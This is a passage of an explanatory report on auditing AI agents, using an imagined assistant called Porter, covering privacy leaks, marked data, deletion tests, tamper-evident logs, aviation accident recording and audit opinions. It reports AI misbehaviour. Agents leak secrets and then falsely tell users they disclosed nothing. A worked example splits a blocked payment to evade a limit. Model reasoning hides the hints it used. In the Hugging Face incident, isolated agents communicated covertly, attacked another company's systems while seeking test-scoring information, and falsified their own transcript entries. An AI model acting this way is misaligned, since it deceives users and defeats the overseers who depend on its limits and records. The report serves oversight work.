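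Retention periods also differed within a company. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, but kept human-reviewed copies for three years. Most of these policies date from May 2025 and may have changed since. King and colleagues studied only documents, so they could not tell whether the companies followed their policies.

### Secrets revealed by an agent's choices

An agent can reveal a private fact without stating it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads on one website that its user holds a post in a trade union. The agent then registers the user for a community event on another website, where people can register through the union or as individuals. By choosing the union option, the agent reveals the user's membership to the event's organisers.

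Shahriar and colleagues call this a behavioural side channel. If S is the private fact, O the choice that the second website observes, and V everything else that website knows, a side channel exists when, for some choice o and two possible facts s and s′:

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

The agent's choices depend on the secret. The researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six models and told each agent not to disclose personal details. Agents that knew a secret revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message falsely told the user it had disclosed nothing.

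These were laboratory agents, and the researchers designed every page to offer an option that matched the secret. Ordinary websites will not always offer one, so the rate for a product like Porter could be much lower. But searching Porter's traffic for the word "union" might not find this leak. An auditor could invent 400 customers, give 200 of them a union membership, send Porter to the same page for each customer, and compare its choices for the two groups.

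### Marked data

Marked data consists of unique invented details, such as an email address that the auditor gives to only one company. If a stranger writes to that address, the company or someone it shared data with has probably leaked it.

Farooqi, Musa and colleagues tried this in *CanaryTrap* (2020) with 1,024 apps that connected to Facebook accounts. They gave each app its own email address and watched the inboxes for more than a year. Addresses given to 16 apps received mail from senders that the researchers could not match to the app. Nine of these apps had disclosed a relationship with the sender, for example as a partner website. The other seven had not, and addresses given to three of those received spam or scams, including a ransom demand. Even then, the app may not have sold the address, since a thief could have stolen it.

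The researchers also tested a way to use fewer email addresses by having apps share them. They placed the apps in a grid and gave each app one address for its row and one for its column, so that mail to both would identify the app. In a 32-by-32 grid, 64 addresses would be enough for 1,024 apps. This version detected nine of the 16 apps, with no false positives. It missed the others mostly because apps treated their two addresses differently. An auditor with its own mail server can create as many addresses as it likes, so it has little reason to accept these missed detections.

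For Porter, the auditor could put 200 marked addresses in the inboxes of invented customers. Suppose the company leaks them all, and each has an independent 2% chance of receiving a telltale message. The chance of at least one signal is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

If no message arrives, there may still have been a leak, because the 2% is an assumption. If the chance for each address were only 0.2%, the auditor would receive a message just 33% of the time after a leak. The addresses are also unlikely to be independent. A single buyer might acquire all 200 and use them to build advertising profiles without sending an email.

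The auditor can test the assumption by passing another 200 addresses to a marketing list. If four of them receive mail, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%. The chance of detecting a leak from Porter would then be between 63% and almost 100%. The auditor should also keep some addresses that it gives to nobody, because spammers sometimes guess addresses.

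Marked files have a similar weakness. Some contain a beacon, a hidden link that alerts the auditor when someone opens the file. *WiP* (2024), a paper on decoys in computer security, notes that a beacon may never alert the auditor if the person reads the file offline.

### Access requests

European law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and California law gives a similar right. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that people can usually also learn exactly who received their data, not just the categories of recipient. This could fill the gap that Jazlan and colleagues found in eight privacy policies.

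An invented customer has no legal right to make such a request, so an audit office would need real volunteers. Each volunteer could use Porter for a month, record what Porter read, and then compare that record with the company's reply. If Porter had remembered the blood test but the reply left it out, the company's search was incomplete. A full reply would be weaker evidence of a complete search, because the company decides which systems to search.

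### "Not used for training"

Porter's company could train a model on email without any outsider seeing data move. Researchers have tried to detect such training from the model's behaviour with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, so the tester measures the probability it assigns to the text and compares the result with a cut-off.

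The tests work poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried them on models with public training data and up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. One reason is that a model sees most texts only once or a few times among a vast number of others. Another is that ordinary emails resemble one another, so a model may easily predict "your appointment is confirmed" without having seen that email.

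The test is sounder with marked data. The auditor generates 1,000 random codes, picks one at random, and puts it in emails that Porter reads. Months later, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 codes. If the model never trained on the emails, the planted code has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. If it does rank first, that is strong evidence against the company. If it does not, the model may still have trained on the emails without retaining the code, or the company may have removed long numbers before training. The auditor also needs access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary Porter account would not provide.

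To reach a firmer conclusion, the auditor needs data lineage records, which show where each training set came from, which programs altered it and which models used it. With these records, the auditor can follow a marked email through every system that copied it, and can pick training examples at random and trace each one back to its source. The company writes the records itself, so the auditor should compare them with storage logs of which programs opened the email store. If a program read millions of emails the week before a training run, the company would need to explain why.

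Random samples alone cannot show that a training set contains no emails. By the rule of three, finding no email in 3,000 randomly sampled examples rules out only rates above about 0.1%, so a training set of 100 million examples could still contain about 100,000 emails. Searching the whole set for marked phrases is more sensitive, but would miss an email that another model had summarized in different words.

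The auditor must also check models other than Porter's main one. The company's promise covers every model, so using customers' emails to train the filter that detects planted instructions would break it. Engineers might not think of the filter when asked about training.

### "Deleted"

Vekaria and colleagues deleted their chat histories between tests, but acknowledged that they could not tell whether the companies' servers had deleted anything. Farooqi and colleagues learned a little more because they had used marked addresses. They asked a sample of the apps to delete their data, and 48% did not respond. A few confirmed the deletion but kept using the data. Mail to a marked address can expose a false confirmation, but a lack of mail would not prove that the data was gone.

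With inside access, the auditor can create test accounts, fill them with marked emails, request deletion and search for the marks 30 days later. Porter claims that no more than one deletion request in 1,000 fails. The auditor would need 2,995 deletions without a failure to confirm this, which is practical because software can make most of the requests and searches.

The search has to include copies in other forms. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of children's conversations with its Alexa assistant after parents had asked the company to delete them. Amazon paid $25 million to settle. For Porter, such a copy would be the note about the blood test, or a numerical index of the email that helps the agent search.

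Backups can make the promise impossible to keep. Suppose Porter's company erases an email from its live systems ten days after a request but keeps each daily backup for 90 days. The last backup to contain the email dates from day 9, so a copy survives until day 99. The auditor can discover this from the retention settings alone. It should then ask the company to restore an old backup on an isolated machine, because restoring a backup can bring back deleted emails unless the company repeats the deletions. Some companies avoid the problem by encrypting each user's data with a separate key and destroying the key on request. At those companies, the auditor has to check for copies of the key.

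A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. An April audit would have been out of date within weeks, even though OpenAI had not chosen to change its practices.

Deleting stored data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. King and colleagues note that the FTC has required three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete both the data and the resulting algorithms. Porter's promise covers only stored copies, and an auditor should make that clear.

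### Protecting private data during an audit

Searching Porter's servers can expose real people's emails, so auditors should use invented customers by default. Vekaria and colleagues used their own accounts for the private websites, so the health records in their tests belonged to the research team.

Some checks require real data, since a company might treat test accounts differently. The auditor can write a search and have it run inside the company's systems, returning only a count. It might count the training examples that match any email in Porter's storage. The auditor needs to read the program and test it on planted examples first, because a broken search could return zero even if there were matches. Very small counts can identify someone, so the program could report them as "fewer than ten". To check a claim that allows no emails at all, it would also have to report whether the count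 was zero.

If a human auditor must read real emails, the sample should be small, and the company's machine should record every file the auditor opens. Contracts should limit what the auditor can keep and for how long. The auditor should also undergo the same deletion test as the company, to check that the audit hasn't left another copy of the data.

### The FTC's privacy assessors at Facebook

Regulators have ordered outside checks of privacy promises before. In 2012, the FTC settled charges that Facebook had misled users about who could see their data. The settlement required an independent assessor to report on the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC as the assessor, with the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

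PwC's reports were favourable. The one for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance throughout the period. Yet in December 2015, *The Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. A personality quiz app had collected the data on an estimated 87 million people. Facebook had accepted assurances that Cambridge Analytica had deleted it.

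The design of the assessments helps explain the result, because PwC started from statements by Facebook's management and tested controls that Facebook had selected. The FTC released only redacted reports, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly PwC examined Facebook's supervision of apps. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) warns of "audit-washing", in which weak criteria give a misleading impression of a system. Facebook's case shows that this can happen even when the auditor is a large firm approved by a regulator.

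In July 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and announced a new order that required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, rather than rely mainly on what managers said. The order banned Facebook from misleading the assessor and let the FTC remove an assessor it distrusted. The assessor would report every quarter to a new privacy committee of the board. Facebook also had to tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days about incidents affecting 500 or more users.

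Facebook still paid for the work, but the findings became more critical. In May 2023, the FTC said the new assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The stricter rules may be the reason, although the assessor and the programme had also changed by then.

A weaker part of the 2019 order required Facebook to suspend apps that did not certify that they followed its policies. Farooqi and colleagues report that Facebook found these certifications hard to verify. Cambridge Analytica's assurance that it had deleted the data had the same weakness.

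### The FTC's 2026 demands

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. An unnamed source quoted in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) said the subpoenas demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. The source said the agency also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry had begun that summer. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

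Asking for marketing materials and internal documents together lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. If it finds deception, it can sue. The subpoenas are not accusations, and the agency does not have to publish what it learns.

Documents also have limits as evidence, since a deletion policy and a manager's account of it would not reveal a copy of the data in a forgotten backup. If the inquiry ends in a settlement, the FTC could order regular outside assessments and model the assessor's powers on its 2019 Facebook order. For an AI agent, the order should also let the assessor plant marked data and search training sets and backups for it.

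## Keeping records that allow an incident to be reconstructed

When Porter buys the wrong ticket or sends a private file to a stranger, an investigator has to find out what happened in that case. This depends on records the agent's software made at the time, before anyone knew they would be needed. Airlines have worked under such a system for decades.

### How aviation investigates accidents

An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the pilots' speech and other sounds on the flight deck. American rules list at least 88 measurements that a modern airliner's data recorder must store, such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls, so an airline cannot leave out one that might embarrass it. The data recorder must keep at least the latest 25 hours, in a case that can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a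 fire at 1,100°C and a month in deep water.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes and enforces the safety rules. The NTSB can therefore criticise the regulator without criticising itself. It cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and the FAA can decline its recommendations. An audit office for AI agents would need a similar separation between auditing and investigating incidents. If the office had given Porter a clean report in January and the agent failed in March, auditors investigating the failure would have a reason to overlook whatever they had missed.

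Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's final reports as evidence in a claim for damages. The NTSB also cannot release cockpit audio to the public, though it can publish a transcript. These limits make it easier for pilots and engineers to admit mistakes. Injured passengers can still sue, and can use the facts investigators collected.

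### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing workers had opened the panel, known as a door plug, so that others could repair rivets. Someone then closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

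The data recorder held about 68 hours of readings, including the whole flight. The voice recorder was designed to keep only two hours of sound, and it recorded over older sound as long as it had power. The airline's manual told crews to cut the power after an accident, but this crew did not. By the time maintenance staff reached the plane, the oldest surviving sound dated from about 1 hour 20 minutes after the blowout, more than an hour after the plane landed.

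The captain and a flight attendant tried repeatedly to talk over the intercom and failed. Because of the loss, the NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise was to blame, so it could not tell whether the remedy was new equipment, a new procedure or better training.

By the NTSB's count, overwritten cockpit audio has hampered more than 20 of its investigations since 2018. In 2016, the UN's aviation agency called for 25-hour voice recorders on planes made from 2021. Europe required them, but the United States still required only two hours of recording at the time of the accident (Carrier Management, 2024). In May 2024, Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners from the following year and gave airlines until 2030 to fit them to existing planes.

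An agent's records should be kept for longer than people take to notice a fault. Porter's user may not spot a wrong payment until the card statement arrives weeks later. Keeping the records also shouldn't depend on someone remembering to act during a crisis, so a complaint, refund or disputed payment could automatically stop the software from deleting the related records.

There was also no record of the door plug being opened, and a longer recording would not have filled that gap. Boeing's procedures required workers to create a record whenever they undid finished work, which would have triggered an inspection afterwards. Nobody did, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the plug.

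### What an agent's recorder must hold

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did. The table applies them to an imaginary dispute in which Porter paid $340 for a hotel room and the user denies approving that price.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What Porter's record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The payee, amount, time and card, and the bank's response |
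| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals, as well as the final payment |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rule? | Every field needed to apply the rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the user to Porter, any second agent and the booking tool |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against undetected changes |

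Lifecycle coverage is easy to neglect. Suppose a filter blocked the $340 payment for exceeding a limit, and Porter then made two payments of $170. A log of only successful actions would show two ordinary payments, with no sign that Porter had evaded the limit. The software should also record the start and end of each stage. Otherwise, if the log contains no approval, the auditor cannot tell whether Porter skipped the approval stage or the software failed to record it.

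Nian and colleagues compared earlier tools and proposals with their five conditions and found that none met all five. This is partly because they chose the conditions themselves. The gaps were largest in lifecycle coverage and integrity, which is the more useful finding.

### How one missing field makes compliance undecidable

The testable version of Porter's payment claim requires approval of both the payee and the amount. Suppose Porter's log contains these two entries:

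- 9:02: the user approved a payment to the hotel.
- 9:04: Porter paid the hotel $340.

The user insists that the approval screen showed $240, and the company insists that it showed $340. Both accounts fit the log because the software did not record the amount displayed.

Nian and colleagues state the general rule. Let π be a policy that depends on certain fields, and L the log. If one of those fields is missing from every step that could help to decide the matter, the result of checking the policy is neither "comply" nor "violate":

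π(L) = ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the log doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Among Porter's 12 million payments in the audit period, the auditor could still identify those with no approval, but could not confirm that any of the others complied. Recording every web page that Porter visited would not help. The missing amount would have taken only a few bytes to store, but nobody can recover it six months later.

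An audit office should therefore decide which claims it wants to check, identify the fields it needs to check them, and require every company to record those fields. Aviation's list of measurements serves the same purpose.

Investigators can sometimes recover a little information when a log is missing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor who knows the signals can work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, its success rate was only 22% to 24%, compared with about 4% at best for the alternatives. The method might show which of several agents wrote an email, but not whether the user approved it.

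### Hash chains and signatures

An ordinary log is weak evidence in a dispute with the company that keeps it, because an engineer can change an entry without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses the same kind of short code that can identify Porter's standing instructions, and works as follows:

1. The software records Porter's first action and computes a hash of the record.
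2. It copies that hash into the second record, then computes a hash of the whole second record.
3. It copies the second hash into the third record, and so on.

If H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data, the hash of record i is:

h_i = H(record_i ∥ h_(i−1))

Suppose an engineer changes the amount in the second record from $340 to $240. The record's hash no longer matches the copy in the third record. To hide the change, the engineer would have to recompute every later hash. A company that controls the whole log can do this quickly, so someone else needs a copy of the latest hash. If the company sent that hash to the audit office every hour, a rewritten log would no longer match the office's copies.

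A digital signature adds evidence of who made the record. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This exposes changes by outsiders who lack the secret key, but the company has it and could alter an entry and sign it again. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above logs that only have a hash chain. However, the copy of the hash outside the company's control is more important than the signature for guarding against a dishonest company.

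Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that combines these methods. It records what the agent proposed to do, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records which sources the agent had read, which software version was running, and which other agent, if any, requested the action.

The recorder groups its entries into batches, typically of 100. It combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. An auditor can then confirm that an entry belongs to the batch by checking about seven hashes instead of all 100. If M_t is the final hash of batch t, the recorder links it to the batch before:

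R_t = H(M_t ∥ R_(t−1))

It then publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. This is useful when two companies in a dispute don't trust each other's servers. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a simpler service may be better if the parties have already agreed on an auditor, as they would have if a law created an audit office.

They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows how often each level of protection revealed the change.

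| Protection | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Reordered entries | Two rival versions of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and batches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain, batches and publication | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Only publication revealed that someone had kept two complete, internally consistent versions of the log, which could be shown to different people.

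### What the records cost

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per action and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Finishing a batch could take around 30 milliseconds. They estimated that publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain. Most of the actions were artificial, but a check on 38 actions from real coding sessions showed a similar pattern.

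Nian and colleagues report a much longer median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system called Aegis, which took no more than 23.1 milliseconds on 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls. The two medians measure different work, because Aegis produces a signed record and also intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules and decides whether to allow it. Users would hardly notice either delay, since a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

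False alarms could be a bigger nuisance than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that its developers tried, but also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would hold up 144,000 of Porter's 12 million payments. A company could avoid these holdups by recording actions without blocking any, but it would lose the protection against attacks.

Storage should not be an obstacle either. If Porter took 50 actions a day for each of its 2 million users, six months of records at 512 bytes each would occupy about 9.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Copies of the emails and web pages that Porter read would need far more space.

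### What a tamper-evident log does not prove

An intact hash chain shows that nobody has altered the recorded entries since the hashes left the company, but not that the software recorded everything. If engineers gave Porter a bank transfer tool that bypassed the recorder, the chain would stay intact while the log omitted those transfers. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness was not one of their goals, but they suggest forcing all tool calls through a program in secure hardware, similar to the hardware that can confirm which model is running. An auditor can also compare the log with the payment processor's records, as when checking the approval step.

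The chain also does not show that an entry was true when the software made it. An attacker who controls the computer can feed false entries into the recorder, which will hash them like any others.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but even a complete log of that reasoning may not show what caused the action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with hints to the answer. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave written reasoning out of their recorder, partly for privacy and partly because some model suppliers may forbid customers from storing it.

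An investigator can still test the reasoning. If Porter wrote that it chose the $340 hotel because it was close to the station, the investigator could rerun the task with the hotel's address changed to one across town. If Porter still chose it, the location was probably not the reason. The reason might instead be a planted instruction on the hotel's website, which the investigator could remove in the next rerun.

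### European logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's supplier and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as a data protection law, provides otherwise.

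These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not booking hotels, so the Act would not require logs of most of what Porter does. The rules could apply if an employer used Porter to choose between job applicants, but they would still leave much of the log's design to the company. The Act specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and it does not require hash chains or signatures. A log could therefore meet the six-month rule and still lack a field that an auditor needs.

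### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but nobody had yet traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI had extensive records of its agents' activity, but nobody there had connected that activity to the intrusion.

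OpenAI published its own account in August, after outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings. It had also invited a separate investigation by two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths of the two reports as 37 and 91 pages.

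For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed much of an attack by AI agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem to have been looking mainly for information about how an automated test would score them. The investigators could follow the order of events, see how agents assigned work to one another and read the reasoning of agents that joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

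Almost all of the evidence came from OpenAI. It supplied 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered questions. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack.

The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that played other roles. After they reported gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. To check how complete the material was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. An auditor could check Porter's log the same way, by picking payments from the bank's records and looking for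 each one in the log.

The transcripts also had flaws that better recording could have prevented. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed one command when a different one had run. Wijk and colleagues found that these cases were small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the software stored them, so the recorder has to run where the agent cannot access it.

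Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a model from a different developer, at least for a second reading, would have reduced that risk.

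OpenAI also limited what Wijk and colleagues could examine. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not cover earlier incidents during training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues took no fee and state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, as is the case with most investigations that involve secrets.

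According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators of AI incidents should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A law that created an audit office could grant these powers and let the investigators choose the dates and questions, much as NTSB investigators can ask questions without an airline's permission.

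### Why the company should not be the only keeper

Hugging Face had its own evidence that something had gone wrong, but people harmed by an agent often won't have any. A company that holds the only record can control what others learn from it.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its cameras recorded what happened.

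Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said the staff had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video ten days after the meeting and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

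Even on the law firm's more charitable account, the regulator depended on the company to play the video and explain it. If the regulator had been able to get a full copy directly on the first day, neither a bad connection nor a selective presentation would have mattered. An audit office should take its own copy of the relevant log as soon as it opens an investigation, and compare that copy with the hashes it already holds.

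### Millions of private sessions

Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, and a few dozen end in an accident. Most accidents are obvious, so investigators know which flight recorder to collect. Porter works for 2 million people, and an error such as a misdirected email may leave no visible damage, so someone has to notice it before anyone thinks to check the log.

A full record of Porter's sessions would also be more private than a cockpit recording, which captures professionals at work. It would contain blood tests, bank balances and letters from people who have never heard of Porter. Criminals would want to steal it, and lawyers in a divorce might demand it. Keeping it could also conflict with the company's promise to delete data within 30 days of a request.

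One way to limit the danger is to keep full records of only a random sample of sessions. If a fault affected 250 users a day, a 1% sample would capture two or three cases daily, enough to reveal a pattern within a few weeks. But the session of the woman with the $340 hotel bill would have only a 1% chance of being recorded. Sampling therefore works better for measuring how often faults occur than for explaining a particular one.

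The company could instead store each user's log on the user's phone or computer. It would hold no central collection for a thief to steal, and an investigator would need the user's agreement to read a log. However, people lose phones, and a user in a dispute could delete an inconvenient entry. The company could keep the hashes, which would expose such changes but could not restore the missing entry. An investigator studying a fault that affected thousands of users would also have to ask each of them for a copy.

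Sealed logs seem the best basis for resolving disputes. The company encrypts and keeps every record, and an investigator opens only the relevant ones. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read nothing else. The hash chain also covers the encrypted data, so the auditor can confirm that the opened entries are the originals.

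This design assumes that the company cooperates, because the company holds the master key, from which its software derives all the others. It could refuse to hand over an entry's key or claim to have lost it. If the company and the audit office each held half of the master key, neither could read the log alone, but the office would also need a backup in case a half was lost or withheld. For individual disputes, users could receive the keys to their own entries from the start.

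With sealed logs, the company can also delete a record by destroying its key, which leaves the hash chain intact. The company also has to destroy the key for the whole batch, because its software can recreate an entry's key from it. Before destroying the batch key, it has to re-encrypt the remaining entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this would always satisfy European privacy law.

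Porter's company could sensibly seal a short record of every payment, sent message and deletion, and keep it for at least six months. The record would include the amount shown on the approval screen but not the emails Porter read. The company could keep fuller records for a small sample of users who had agreed to it. Porter's privacy policy would have to explain that the short records are kept after an ordinary deletion request, and for how long. Some incidents would still be only partly explained, particularly when the cause was in an email that nobody had kept.

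## Publishing results and running a public dashboard

An auditor who cannot get the evidence to settle a claim has to state this in the published report. Financial auditors have standard wording for this and for problems of varying severity, and an audit office could adapt it to claims about agents.

### Four kinds of conclusion

Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor gives a clean opinion when the accounts are fair "in all material respects". PCAOB's *AS 3105* allows three other outcomes. A qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, an adverse opinion rejects them, and in a disclaimer the auditor declines to give an opinion. IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, the South African regulator's copy of the international standard, has the same three.

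The choice of opinion depends on how large the problem is and how far it spreads. According to CPA Ireland's *SLAAA Completion Reporting Article*, a material problem confined to one part of the accounts leads to a qualified opinion, and a pervasive one leads to an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. The auditor has to judge whether a problem is pervasive, and a problem in a single item can be if that item makes up a large share of the accounts.

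The audit office should publish a separate conclusion for each claim about an agent. A single verdict on Porter would average a good record on deletion with a bad one on planted instructions, and a customer may care about only one of them.

Companies can abuse disclaimers. A company could commission an audit of five claims, withhold the evidence on the worst one, and advertise that it had been audited. IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist for national audit offices, tells them to refuse an engagement if limits set by management would force a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit. An office with a legal duty to examine all five claims could not refuse, so it should publish the disclaimer and explain whether the company withheld the evidence or nobody could have obtained it. Sometimes a supplier holds the missing evidence. XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards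 body, notes that missing information from outside sources may lead to more conclusions that are not clean under the new international standard for sustainability audits.

### A model opinion on Porter

An opinion on Porter's five claims might read as follows.

> The audit office examined five claims about Porter, covering every version that customers used at default settings between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The office chose the tests and paid for them from a levy on companies that sell agents.

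| Claim | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Porter asks before every payment | Qualified | True except on 11 March, when the approval software crashed and Porter made 2,900 payments without approval. On the other 180 days, 100 of about 12 million payments lacked approval. The limit is one in 10,000. |
| It resists at least 99% of planted instructions | Adverse | Porter acted on 12 of 500 new attacks, or 2.4%. The limit is 1%. |
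| The company publishes serious incidents within 15 days | Adverse | The company published 18. The auditor found seven more. |
| It deletes data within 30 days of a request | Clean | The auditor made 3,000 test requests and found no remaining data. |
| It does not train on users' email | No opinion | The sampled training data contained no email, but the auditor could not rule out models that the company had not mentioned. |

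> The first four conclusions have assurance level AAL-2. For these, the auditor assumed the company did not hide data or records outside the sampled systems. The opinion does not cover the company's other products, the security of its models, or whether users read the approval screen. The opinion expires on 31 December 2027. The conclusion on payments lapses sooner if Porter gains a new way to pay, and the one on deletion lapses sooner if the company changes its storage or suppliers. The adverse conclusions stand until a retest.

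The payment claim was the hardest to judge. The problem is material because the unapproved payments exceeded the limit. Nearly all of them came from one crash, so a qualified conclusion is fair if the company has since made Porter stop paying whenever the approval software fails. If it hasn't, the next crash would lead to more unapproved payments, and an adverse conclusion would be fairer.

Favourable conclusions should lapse when the agent changes, because its configuration may no longer match the one that was audited. Adverse conclusions should remain in force after a change, since a company could otherwise erase a bad result by releasing a trivial update.

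### What to publish and what to hold back

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public could get a summary or a redacted version, while the full report goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

For Porter, the public version should include the full opinion, the number of tests and failures, any refusal of access, and the number of redactions with the reason for each. Only regulators should see attacks that still work, details of the filters, real users' data, and the names of employees who gave evidence. The office should withhold something only if publishing it would help an attacker or expose a person.

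Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The US Government Accountability Office sends a draft to the agency it has examined, usually allows up to 30 days for comments, and prints the agency's written reply in the final report, so the agency can publicly dispute a finding but not rewrite it.

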